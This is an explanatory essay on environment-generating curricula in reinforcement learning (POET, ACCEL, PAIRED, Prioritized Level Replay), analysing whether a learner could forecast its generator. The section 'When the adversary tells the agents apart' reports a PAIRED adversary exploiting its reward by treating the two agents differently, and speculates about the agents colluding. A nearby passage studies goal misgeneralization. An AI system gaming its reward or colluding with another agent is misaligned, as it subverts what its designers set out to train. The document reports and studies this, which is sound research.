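Suppose there are three walkers, A, B and C, and C walks with one leg raised. On flat ground this wastes energy, so the walkers rank A, B, C from best to worst. Scaling the ranks from 0.5 for the best to −0.5 for the worst gives (0.5, 0, −0.5) for A, B and C. On high stumps C's gait helps, and the order is C, A, B, which gives (0, −0.5, 0.5). The distance between the terrains is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.22. A gentle slope that left the walkers in their flat-ground order would be at distance zero from flat ground, however different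 it looked.

On the original terrains, POET needed about 82% more training steps with this measure to produce the same variety and difficulty, but the measure let it use terrains that cannot be described with a few numbers. Enhanced POET draws the ground with a compositional pattern-producing network, a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections, so the landscapes can become steadily more intricate. The researchers counted how many new terrains passed the filter against all walkers so far and were eventually solved. The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET, but was still rising at 60,000 in the enhanced version.

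The change makes POET harder for a learner to forecast. In the original version, transfers aside, a walker would need only its own score and the numbers describing the terrains to apply the filter and the novelty measure. In the enhanced version, novelty depends on how every other walker performs, including the retired ones.

### The same mutations under a different filter

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, kept the random mutations but replaced the filter. Their method, ACCEL, trains a single learner on a store of levels. After the learner practises on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random edits to the level, such as adding or removing walls in a maze. It then runs the learner on the edited version and stores that version if the learner's estimated regret is high. The method depends on similar levels having similar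 regret, so that small changes to a useful level often produce another useful one.

The invented terrains below show how the two filters differ, assuming ACCEL could measure regret exactly and kept levels with regret of at least 100.

| Terrain | Learner's score | Best possible score | Regret | POET's filter | Regret filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stumps | 280 | 300 | 20 | keeps | discards |
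| Medium gaps | 120 | 300 | 180 | keeps | keeps |
| Wide gaps | 20 | 300 | 280 | discards | keeps |
| Gaps too wide to cross | 20 | 20 | 0 | discards | discards |

POET keeps the low stumps even though the learner has already solved them, because its upper limit of 300 is above the score of 230 that counts as a solution. It discards the wide gaps because it cannot distinguish them from the impossible ones. ACCEL estimates regret from positive value loss, so it may keep some levels that exact regret would rule out.

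In the walking experiments, ACCEL's learner solved 12% of new terrains that met all three difficulty thresholds, compared with 1% for Prioritized Level Replay, which does not edit its levels. ACCEL used less than 0.5% of the simulated steps POET used. ACCEL's learner rarely succeeded on six of POET's hardest terrains, but the comparison was uneven because it faced a new layout on every attempt, while POET had trained a specialist for one fixed layout of each terrain.

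Parker-Holder and colleagues also followed one maze through its descendants. They tested four versions of the learner, saved at different points in training, on several generations of the maze. All four could solve generation 27, but only the two most experienced did well on generation 63. Every edit to the maze was random, and the match with the learner's ability came from the choice of which edits to keep. Someone who saw only the surviving mazes might conclude that a designer was raising the difficulty to keep up with the learner.

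Training the editor did not help in one test on mazes. The learner solved 79% of unfamiliar mazes when the edits were random and 74% when a second network had learned to make edits that raised positive value loss, a difference within the margin of error. It solved 58% when the researchers replaced the edits with new random levels.

### Forecasting from lineage or from purpose

A learner could forecast its next terrain from lineage, by expecting it to resemble the parent terrain. This would let the learner predict what kinds of obstacle will appear and roughly how large they will be. It could also forecast from purpose, by expecting the terrain to be just beyond its current ability, and so predict whether the obstacles will be larger or smaller than before and how well it will do at first. The learner could not predict the exact layout either way, because that comes from the random seed.

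To compare them, suppose a parent terrain has a maximum stump height of 1.0 and its child differs only in that height. POET changes the height in steps of 0.2, up to a limit of 5.0, so 26 heights are possible, including zero. Mutation produces 0.8 and 1.2 equally often. Suppose the filter and the ranking then favour harder terrains, so that nine in ten admitted children have a height of 1.2.

| Forecast | Average log loss, in nats |
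|---|---|
| All 26 heights equally likely | 3.26 |
| Purpose: probably between 1.2 and 1.8 | 1.88 |
| Lineage: 0.8 or 1.2, equally likely | 0.69 |
| Lineage and the effect of selection | 0.33 |

(The purpose forecast gives a total probability of 0.9 to the four heights from 1.2 to 1.8 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 22.)

Knowing an environment's lineage removes most of the uncertainty because mutations are small. Knowing about selection removes a further 0.37 nats, but the learner can get this benefit without attributing a purpose to POET, since a reaction model that contains the thresholds and the ranking rule would make the same prediction.

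Assuming that its terrain was chosen for a purpose would also mislead the learner in some situations. A designer who wanted a struggling walker to improve might move it to an easier terrain. POET keeps the walker on the same terrain, and doesn't mutate that terrain until the walker's score reaches 200. This changes only if a better walker replaces it or the terrain is retired. A designer might also choose wide gaps that the walker could master with practice, but POET would discard them if the walker's first score was below 50.

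Even specialists have trouble naming an objective for POET. Parker-Holder and colleagues list it as minimax, meaning that the generator seeks the terrain with the lowest score. A generator that did only this would produce impassable terrain, which POET's filter forbids. Revising the objective to "the lowest score that the filter allows" fits the main text of the POET paper but not its pseudocode, which would rank a moderately hard terrain with an unusual mix of obstacles first.

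Like the thermostat, POET's filter is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, because its limits would stay at 50 and 300 even if terrains with scores between them stopped teaching the walkers anything. An objective model would be useful if Wang and colleagues adjusted the limits during training, because it could help predict the new limits.

### What the walkers can track

POET's walkers cannot use any of these forecasts. Like the two-legged walker of Portelas and colleagues, each receives 24 numbers about its body and the ground ahead. Its network has two hidden layers of 40 units and no recurrent connections, so it keeps no memory of earlier steps and the same 24 numbers always lead to the same action. The walker does not receive its score, the terrain's description or any record of earlier terrains.

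A POET walker also has little to forecast for most of training. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022) points out that a walker trains only on its own terrain until a transfer copies it to another, so its next task is almost always the one it has just done.

The walker still benefits from the resemblance between parent and child terrains, because the new terrain starts with a walker that has already practised on a similar one. POET's copying procedure exploits this resemblance, so the walker doesn't need to represent it. Very little else carries over. POET resets the learning rate and the optimiser's running averages when it copies the walker, so these hold no record of how the terrains have been changing.

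ACCEL's maze learner is better equipped, since it has a recurrent memory and sees only part of the maze at a time. Remembering the previous maze could help if the next one were an edited copy, but ACCEL draws its training levels from a store of 4,000, so consecutive ones are often unrelated. The learner does meet an edited copy straight after the original when ACCEL measures its regret, but ACCEL doesn't update the learner's weights from that run. Even if the learner's memory lasted from one maze to the next, training would do little to teach it to use the connection. The resemblance can also be misleading, as Parker-Holder and colleagues show with three edited versions of one maze that look similar from the starting point but need different routes to the goal.

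### Evolutionary generators in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems mutate more kinds of things and select environments in new ways. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) applies ACCEL to pairs of levels and tasks, which are usually impossible to solve when paired at random. Many newer systems use language models to write the environments. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two of these: OMNI-EPIC, which filters new environments by how interesting they are, and SimWorld Studio, which builds three-dimensional scenes and checks them for physical and visual errors.

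One of these systems has an explicit objective. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, use a language model to write both the environments and the policies as Python programs. After each round, the system finds the mixture of policies with the best worst-case success rate across all the environments so far. The language model then writes several altered versions of the latest environment, and the system keeps the one on which this mixture does worst:

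θ_new = argminⱼ E[U(π, θⱼ)]

where θⱼ is a candidate environment, U is the success rate and the average is over policies π in the mixture.

A model of the objective is correct here by construction, but it predicts only which candidate will win. Predicting the candidates requires knowing the parent environment and how the language model tends to edit code. Because an impossible level would always win, the researchers add handwritten checks that mazes are solvable. The maze policies see the entire grid, so a forecast of the next maze would not help them solve it.

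Fan, Yu and colleagues at Tencent (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, separate how tasks evolve from how they are matched to the learner. The tasks are for language models that operate a computer through text commands. Without reference to the learner's performance, other language models make each task harder over as many as 15 generations, by adding steps, changing the situation or requiring a rarer skill. A scheduler then releases the tasks in order, moving on only when the learner succeeds in more than six of eight attempts.

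Training on these tasks raised the scores of two Qwen models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, by 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points. Fan and colleagues report better results than with a method that builds new tasks around the learner's failures. In their system, the content of the next task depends on its lineage, and the learner's results affect only when it arrives. A reaction model predicts that timing exactly, because the system repeats each task until at least seven of eight attempts succeed and then moves to the next one in line.

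## An adversary trained to find what the learner fails and another agent can solve

POET changes its terrains at random. In PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), Dennis and colleagues instead train a neural network to build the levels and reward it for each one. By Kenton and colleagues' test, this generator is closer to an agent than the earlier ones because it is still in training. Its objective is also explicit, so if knowing a generator's goal ever helps a learner, it should help here.

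### Three networks and one score

In PAIRED, the generator goes by the name of adversary and the learner by the name of protagonist. A third network, the antagonist, is the second learner whose returns stand in for the best possible ones. Training repeats four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return.
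4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The main experiments used mazes on a grid with 169 free cells. The adversary chose a starting point and a goal, then placed up to 50 walls. The protagonist and antagonist each had a recurrent memory and saw only a five-by-five window of cells and the direction they were facing. An agent that reached the goal at step M, out of a maximum of T, earned a reward of 1 − 0.9M/T, and one that ran out of time earned 0.

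Some invented mazes show what the adversary earns:

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's mean return | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, and both agents solve it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short, and the protagonist usually fails | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Long, and only the antagonist solves it | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Each agent solves it on half its attempts | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

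A minimax adversary would get its highest reward from the sealed maze, which gives no reward in PAIRED because the antagonist fails too. The third and fourth rows show why Dennis and colleagues expect a curriculum to emerge. The adversary gets more reward when the antagonist solves a level quickly, so its best level is the easiest one that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist masters that level, the adversary has to find a harder one.

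The last row shows a weakness in the estimate. The two agents are equally good at that maze, but comparing one agent's best attempt with the other's average still produces a reward of 0.4. The researchers chose this comparison because it made the adversary's reward less noisy.

They also tried giving the protagonist and antagonist the ordinary maze reward instead of one based on regret, and the agents learned to solve more complex mazes. They suspected that regret was too noisy because it made each agent's reward depend on the other's luck. A protagonist trained on regret therefore has some reason to predict the antagonist, but it receives no information about the antagonist.

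### When minimising regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues prove that a policy chosen to minimise its largest regret will succeed on every level where success is possible. The theorem has three conditions:

- Every return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every success beats every failure.
- The gap between the two classes, S_min − F_max, is wider than the spread of returns within either class.
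- There is a single policy that succeeds on every level where any policy could.

In the proof, the policy in the third condition always has a regret smaller than the gap, because it falls short of the best return only by the spread within one class. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap, so minimising the largest regret rules it out.

Maximising the average return gives no such guarantee. In an example from the paper, one policy scores 75 on all five levels, which counts as success. Five other policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. They average 80, so maximising the average selects a policy that fails on one level. The largest regret is 25 for the first policy and 100 for each of the others.

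The maze reward does not meet the second condition. Successes range from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of nearly 0.9, while the gap between the worst success and a failure is 0.1. Suppose one policy solves every maze but earns only 0.2 on a maze where 1.0 was possible, and another is nearly optimal on every maze except a long one, which it fails and where the best return is 0.5. Their largest regrets are 0.8 and 0.5, so minimising the largest regret selects the policy that fails. Changing the reward to 1 − 0.4M/T would restore the guarantee, because successes would then start at 0.6 and differ by at most 0.4.

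The theorem describes the policy that minimises regret, which may differ from the one training finds. Dennis and colleagues show that the protagonist has such a policy at an equilibrium where the adversary and antagonist jointly play their best response to it. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* that training is not guaranteed to reach that equilibrium. If the antagonist stops improving, the protagonist only has to match its performance.

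### Results in mazes

As training went on, PAIRED's adversary built mazes with longer and longer solutions, and the protagonist learned to solve them. Under domain randomisation and minimax training, the solution length that learners could manage hardly grew.

The researchers then tested the learners on mazes designed by hand. Each figure below comes from five training runs with ten attempts each.

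| Share of attempts that succeeded | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

All three methods did well on simpler tests, such as open grids with a few scattered walls. On the hardest maze, PAIRED succeeded 18% of the time, or nine times in fifty.

A second experiment used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an adversary that pushed on its joints. A minimax adversary at full strength reduced the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's adversary left the task feasible, and robots trained against it coped better with unfamiliar mass and friction.

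The way the adversary builds a level also matters. In one variant, it chose the contents of each grid cell in turn. The protagonist then learned to solve mazes with paths of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. The researchers attribute this to an untrained adversary of this kind building mostly impossible mazes. Both agents score zero on those, so the adversary has nothing to learn from.

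### What the protagonist could infer

A protagonist with a model of the adversary's objective could draw conclusions about a maze before exploring it. The goal is probably reachable, since a sealed maze gives the adversary no reward. The antagonist, which has the same architecture as the protagonist, can probably reach it. The route may well be short, because the antagonist scores higher when it arrives sooner. With a limit of 250 steps, it scores 0.91 for arriving at step 25 and 0.28 for arriving at step 200. The protagonist's usual route probably fails, since regret would otherwise be low.

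These conclusions hold only once the adversary has learned to find mazes that the learner fails and another agent can solve. Early in training, it builds mazes almost at random, and many of them may have no path to the goal.

The conclusion about habits has better evidence. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a mouse that looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes, always running to the corner lowers the mouse's average return by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training that only roughly maximises the average can therefore leave the mouse with this habit. An adversary that maximises regret will concentrate on that 1% of mazes, because the mouse loses most there. The researchers prove that a policy whose largest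 regret is close to the minimum possible cannot keep such a habit. In their grid-world experiments, domain randomisation produced learners that pursued the wrong goal, and regret-based methods reduced their number but did not eliminate them.

In those experiments, the mouse keeps failing on mazes where the corner is empty, and the training updates change its habit without the mouse having to expect the failures. A learner that did expect them could try a second route sooner, before training had changed its weights. But if it always tried the second route first, that would become its new habit, and the adversary would look for mazes where that route failed. Predicting the failures would then become a problem of equilibrium play.

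### How much the inference is worth

In the published mazes, knowing that the goal is reachable would not change what the protagonist should do. It gets no reward for giving up, so it should keep searching even if it thinks the maze is sealed.

Suppose instead that the developers add an exit that either agent can take at any time for a return of 0.25. A quick search finds the goal in 80% of solvable mazes. A long search finds it in the rest, for a return of 0.5. Suppose also that 30% of random mazes are unsolvable, but only 1% of the adversary's. The protagonist has just finished a quick search without success. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a random maze is solvable is now

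0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3) ≈ 0.32

and for one of the adversary's mazes it is

0.99 × 0.2 / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95

| After a failed quick search | Random maze | Adversary's maze |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the goal is reachable | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Expected return from a long search | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Return from leaving | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The protagonist should leave the random maze but keep searching the adversary's. If it treated the adversary's maze as random, it would lose about 0.23 each time it faced this choice. It faces the choice in only about one in five of the adversary's mazes, so the average loss across all of them is about 0.05.

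The 80% is probably too high for the adversary's mazes, because the adversary looks for ones where the usual search fails. If the quick search worked in only 40% of the solvable mazes, the goal would still be reachable in 98% of the mazes where it failed. A failed first search is expected under the adversary's objective, so it is weak evidence that the maze is sealed.

However, if the protagonist never takes the exit, the adversary can gain from building a sealed maze. The antagonist takes the exit for 0.25 and the protagonist gets 0, so the adversary earns 0.25 from a maze that used to earn it nothing. A solvable maze that earned 0.7 would still be better for the adversary, but as the protagonist masters the solvable mazes, it becomes less safe to infer that a given maze is solvable.

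Real generators differ in solvability by more than this. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, a level and a task drawn independently formed a solvable pair 3–4% of the time. When the sampler took the level into account in drawing the task, about 85% of pairs were solvable. After the same failed search, the chance that the problem was solvable would be under 1% with the first sampler and 53% with the second. Neither sampler pursues a goal or responds to the learner, so a learner can't conclude from a high rate of solvable levels that its generator has an objective. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* also reports that the second sampler let plain domain randomisation catch up with ACCEL and Prioritized Level Replay.

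### How fast a count catches up

A frequency model can learn that long searches are worthwhile just by counting how often they succeed, without attributing any goal to the adversary.

Suppose the protagonist has made 100 long searches in random mazes, 32 of them successful, when the developers switch to a fully trained adversary. A successful long search returns 0.5 and leaving returns 0.25, so a long search is worthwhile if it succeeds more than half the time. The new searches succeed 95% of the time, so after 40 of them the protagonist's total is 70 successes in 140 searches, exactly half. With a long search in about one of every five mazes, reaching that point takes about 190 mazes.

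But a protagonist that follows the old count leaves, and so does not learn what a long search would have found. If it keeps searching only one time in ten, as an experiment, it needs about 1,900 mazes. At 250 steps per maze, that is less than half a million steps, still a small part of a PAIRED training run, which can last 250 million.

An objective model can be accurate from the first maze after the switch. Its average log loss in predicting whether a long search will succeed is 0.19 nats, against 1.11 for the old count. But it has this advantage only if the protagonist notices the switch or is told of it, and also knows what the new generator maximises. Suppose the developers later remove the antagonist, so that the adversary becomes minimax and seals nine mazes in ten. A protagonist that knows about the change will leave at once for a return of 0.25, while one that still assumes the adversary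 maximises regret will continue its long searches, which now return about 0.01 on average.

None of the maze experiments tested whether the protagonist had formed such a model. A network trained on a million mazes from a slowly changing source can store the share of solvable mazes in its weights, and would seldom have needed to represent the reason for that share.

### When the adversary tells the agents apart

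The inference that a level is solvable also requires both agents to face the same level. One early experiment seems to have violated this condition. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, describes how PAIRED's inventors tried the method on a simulated robot. The adversary could change the resistance of a joint while the robot was moving. Training did not work. The adversary appeared to distinguish the two agents, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist.

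This is a good strategy for the adversary's reward. If the antagonist scores 0.9 with gentle forces and the protagonist scores 0 with impossible ones, the adversary earns 0.9. If both agents had faced the same level, an impossible task would have earned it nothing. A protagonist that understood the adversary's objective correctly could still have wrongly inferred that its own task must be feasible, if it didn't know that the adversary could apply different forces to each agent.

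Dharna and colleagues did not establish how the adversary told the agents apart. They suggest that the two may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current state revealed which one was in control. They also raise the possibility that the antagonist learned to return to states that the adversary could recognise. That would be a more striking form of collusion, since the antagonist would be signalling to its partner, but no experiment supports it. An adversary that merely pushed harder in states where the protagonist spent more time would have produced the same result.

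The published hopper experiment leaves no room for either explanation. Its adversary observes only the time step, and both agents receive the same forces.

### Why PAIRED was hard to train

Replay and editing methods soon overtook PAIRED, although its maze results had suggested it would become the standard method. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*. The adversary has to make dozens of choices before it gets a single reward, so it is hard to work out which choices mattered. Both agents also keep changing, so a level that earned a high reward early in training may earn nothing later. In mazes, the adversary often settled on a narrow range of designs before training had finished. In one set of experiments, its mazes became emptier as training went on.

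In a car-racing game, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist and never recovered. The adversary found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. The protagonist learned nothing useful from them, so the adversary had no reason to change them, and the tracks became very simple. After five million steps, the protagonist still could not drive a plain round track, which the antagonist drove easily. The adversary maximised regret as its designers intended, but no curriculum emerged, and a frequency model would have predicted its tracks well.

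Mediratta and colleagues tried three changes. An entropy bonus rewarded the networks for keeping their choices varied. Behavioural cloning trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, or each to imitate the other. The third change replaced the learned adversary with ACCEL's random edits and kept PAIRED's regret as the score. The following results are averages over 12 test mazes, after training on mazes with 25 walls at most:

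| Method | Mazes solved |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| With protagonist imitating antagonist | 18% |
| With entropy bonus | 45% |
| With both | 59% |
| Robust Prioritized Level Replay | 64% |

The last two are within the margin of error of each other. In the racing game, an entropy bonus combined with imitation in both directions clearly beat the replay method. In mazes, the third change, random edits, did worse than the entropy bonus.

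Imitation also affects what the protagonist needs to infer. A network that copies the antagonist's actions gets part of the solution, which is more useful than just knowing that a solution exists.

Gur and colleagues had a different remedy for a weak antagonist. In their Flexible PAIRED, which trained agents to use websites, whichever agent does better on a level counts as the antagonist for that level:

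regret = max(R_A, R_P) − ½(R_A + R_P)

where R_A and R_P are the two returns. This is half the difference between them, whichever way round it falls. It significantly outperformed the original on websites, but Dennis and colleagues had found a similar version worse in mazes. Under the flexible rule, a learner can no longer conclude that its own habits will fail. The level may be aimed at the other agent.

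In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, a more recent paper on learned adversaries, the generator builds a maze while the learner explores it, filling in each part just before it comes into view. The generator can then receive a reward for each stretch of the maze instead of a single reward at the end. On mazes that required a key to open a door, this method beat the replay methods, and its lead grew with the size of the maze, although training took about four times as long. The method does not use an antagonist. To keep the generator from building impossible mazes, it gives a score of zero to any level that the learner has never solved.

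Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) abandon regret in *PACE*, arguing that it measures what a perfect learner could gain from a level and so often selects levels that are too hard for the current learner. Their method generates levels at random, makes a trial update to the learner on each, and keeps those that change the learner's weights most. On unfamiliar mazes, its average score over the middle half of the results was 0.964, against 0.808 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The learner could hardly forecast the generator's choices by inspecting itself, because that would require working out in advance how much each possible level would change its weights.

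### Adaptation or an easy start?

Unlike domain randomisation, PAIRED's adversary responds to the learner and tends to begin with easier levels. If most of the benefit came from the easier levels, a learner would have little to gain from modelling the generator, because a fixed supply of easy levels involves no objective to model.

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, separated the effect of the curriculum from the effect of an easy start. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 curricula, five times each, for 350 runs in total. Each level was a terrain described by eight numbers, such as the slope and the height of the stairs, and the robot succeeded if it covered a set distance without falling. Ordinary domain randomisation drew from the full range of terrains. Two controls also drew at random and ignored the learner's results.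 One scaled every terrain down to a tenth of its full difficulty, and the other gave each terrain a random difficulty.

The adaptive methods included PAIRED, ACCEL and Terrain-CL, which is a version of the curriculum that most developers of legged robots use. The table gives success rates for two of the robots, first on random terrains at a quarter of full difficulty and then on structured terrains that no method used in training.

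| Success rate, % | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-range randomisation | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Easy terrains only | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Mixed difficulty | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Terrain-CL | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

On random terrains, almost the whole benefit came from easy levels. They raised Go1's success rate by 26.7 percentage points over full-range randomisation, and Terrain-CL added only 0.7 points more. The test terrains were fairly easy themselves, which somewhat favours the easy control.

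Adaptation mattered more on structured terrains, where Terrain-CL beat the better of the two controls by 3.3 points on Go1 and 8.6 points on Barkour. But mixed difficulty alone accounted for most of the improvement over full-range randomisation, about four-fifths on Go1 and three-fifths on Barkour. On a third robot, the W01-TEK, mixed difficulty alone came within a point of the best adaptive method.

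PAIRED itself did badly. On Go1's random terrains it did worse than full-range randomisation, although its antagonist doubled the amount of simulation it used. Making the protagonist imitate the antagonist changed the protagonist's success rate on random terrains by at most 1.3 points on any robot. With imitation in both directions, PAIRED had the best results of any method on the robot Spot, with a 23.2% success rate on structured terrains, but it almost never succeeded on the Go2. Gilewicz and colleagues tested only one learning algorithm with a fixed budget, and success rates on some robots were still rising at the end, so their results don't rule out that a better-tuned adversary would do well.

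The robots are in one way better candidates for modeling the generator than the maze learners, because the network that controls each robot receives no view of the terrain, so a forecast of what lies ahead could change how it walks. The best available forecast would come from a frequency model under either control condition and from a reaction model under Terrain-CL. Terrain-CL gives each group of 32 simulated robots one terrain shape for the whole run and changes only its difficulty. The difficulty goes up a step if at least half the group succeeds, and down a step if the group covers, on average, less than half the commanded distance. A model with these two thresholds predicts the next difficulty exactly, until the group passes the top step and Terrain-CL assigns it a new difficulty at random.

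## When the curriculum controls facts the learner cannot see

In PAIRED's mazes, the learner could find the walls by exploring, but other facts about a level can stay hidden until it is too late to use them. For example, a driver who cannot see black ice has to choose a speed based on how common ice usually is. If a generator decides how often ice appears in training, the learner learns that frequency and may choose its speed accordingly on roads where ice is much rarer. A model of the generator might then help the learner distinguish patterns that come from the curriculum from those that hold outside training.

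### How Prioritized Level Replay chooses levels

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from Prioritized Level Replay (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), a method designed for games that build each level from a random seed. Before each episode, it either draws a new level from the game or replays one the learner has already played, but it does not design levels itself. It keeps a score for every level played so far.

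The original score is the average size of the learner's errors in predicting its own return. If a level is far too hard, the learner predicts a low return and gets one, so the errors are small. They are also small on a level it has mastered. They tend to be largest on levels it has only begun to solve.

The probability of replaying level i combines its score with the time since the learner last played it:

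P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_S(i) + ρ · P_C(i)

P_S is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the highest-scoring level has rank 1 and β controls how strongly the method favours the top ranks. P_C is proportional to the number of episodes since the learner last visited the level, and ρ sets the balance between the two. The method includes P_C because a level's score describes the learner at the time of that visit, and the learner has changed since.

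Suppose three levels are stored, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.1. Their ranks alone would give probabilities of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. If the learner played the first two one episode ago and the third eight episodes ago, the probabilities become 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24. A reaction model with access to the scores and dates would predict these probabilities exactly.

On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games, the method improved performance on unfamiliar levels in 10 games, but it had no theoretical guarantee. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) supplied one by making two changes. It replaced the score with an estimate of regret, either positive value loss or Maximum Monte Carlo, and it stopped updating the learner's weights on new random levels, using them only to find levels worth storing. This discards training data, but the paper proves that at equilibrium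 the learner minimises its largest regret.

If the learner also trains on random levels, the guarantee weakens quickly. For example, if returns range from 0 to 10 and half the training levels are random, the bound in the paper allows the learner's largest regret to exceed the minimum by 10. Regret can't be greater than 10 in this case, so the bound doesn't limit it.

### When the curriculum's frequencies change the best policy

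Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) identified a problem with this guarantee in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. An adaptive curriculum deliberately shows some levels more often than the world would. This causes a covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a system meets in training and those it meets in use. The researchers call this curriculum-induced covariate shift and work out when it does harm.

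Let τ be everything the learner has seen and done so far on a level, and let θ be the level's parameters. The value of a policy π from that point on is proportional to

Σ_θ P(θ) · P(τ | θ) · V(π | τ, θ)

where P(θ) is how common the level is, P(τ | θ) is how likely that level was to produce this history, and V is the expected return on it. The right P(θ) is the true one, from the setting where developers will use the learner. Training replaces it with the curriculum's.

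If only one θ fits the history, the sum has a single term. Changing P(θ) then multiplies every policy's value by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. A maze curriculum can therefore show long corridors far more often than they occur in random mazes without misleading a learner that can already see the corridor. The only requirement is that the curriculum sometimes shows each level that can occur in the world.

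If several values of θ fit the history, P(θ) determines how much weight each one gets. The curriculum's shift in P(θ) does harm if it changes these weights enough to make a different policy best. Jiang and colleagues call such parameters aleatoric, meaning that some uncertainty about them remains however much data the learner collects.

### A choice between two fruits

Their first experiment uses a game in which the learner crosses up to eight rooms, kicking down a locked door to leave each one. The last room contains an apple and a banana. Only one is correct, and the learner cannot see which. The reward is 3 for eating the apple if it is correct, 10 for eating the banana if it is correct, and 0 for eating the wrong fruit.

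The apple is correct on 70% of levels. Always choosing it earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, so the banana is the better choice. The apple would be better only if it were correct on more than 10/13 of levels, or about 77%. A curriculum can therefore reverse the best policy by raising the share of apple levels by about seven percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues trained learners for 200 million steps, ten times per method. Domain randomisation kept the share of apple levels at the true 70%, but it did not help the learner with the rooms, and the average return levelled off at around 1.0. The robust version of Prioritized Level Replay did worst. The share of apple levels in its curriculum varied widely during training, so the best choice of fruit kept changing, and the learner did not settle on either fruit.

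The simple remedy in this game is for the developers to draw the correct fruit at random with the true 70% probability, while the generator keeps control of the rooms. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. Learners trained this way practised on a growing number of rooms, solved more complex layouts than the others and came to choose the banana whenever they reached the end.

The replay curriculum did less damage in further runs where apples were correct on 50% or 30% of levels. These shares are further from 77%, the point at which the best choice reverses, so the curriculum had to shift them more to reverse it.

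### What the generator's aim predicts

The game is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that the learner always reaches the last room and picks the apple with probability p, and that the generator chooses the fruit and measures regret exactly. On an apple level, the best return is 3 and the learner averages 3p. On a banana level, the best return is 10 and the learner averages 10(1 − p). Its regret is therefore

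- 3(1 − p) on apple levels
- 10p on banana levels

The two regrets are equal when 3 − 3p = 10p, which gives p = 3/13, or about 0.23. The learner's regret is then 30/13, or about 2.31, on both kinds of level, and any other p would increase it on one of them.

The generator must make the learner indifferent between the two fruits. If the apple is correct in a fraction a of levels, choosing the apple earns an average of 3a and choosing the banana earns an average of 10(1 − a). These are equal when a = 10/13. At equilibrium, the generator makes the apple correct 10/13 of the time and the learner picks the apple 3/13 of the time.

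Away from equilibrium, the next level is easy to predict from the generator's aim. If the learner always picks the banana, its regret is 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so the generator will show apple levels. If the learner switches to apples, its regret on banana levels rises to 10, and the generator will show those instead. The table compares three forecasts, assuming that away from equilibrium the generator chooses the level with more regret nine times in ten.

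| Average log loss, in nats | Learner always picks banana | Learner always picks apple | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency model: apple 10/13 of the time | 0.38 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| Reaction model: nine times in ten, the fruit the learner picks less often | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Objective model: nine times in ten, the level with more regret | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The objective model does worst at equilibrium because both kinds of level have the same regret. The aim alone gives no reason to expect one over the other, so the model assigns each a probability of 1/2. A more sophisticated objective model could work out that only a share of 10/13 keeps the learner indifferent, which would reduce its loss to 0.54. But the learner could get the same share by counting apples, and no forecast can achieve a lower expected loss because the generator chooses at random.

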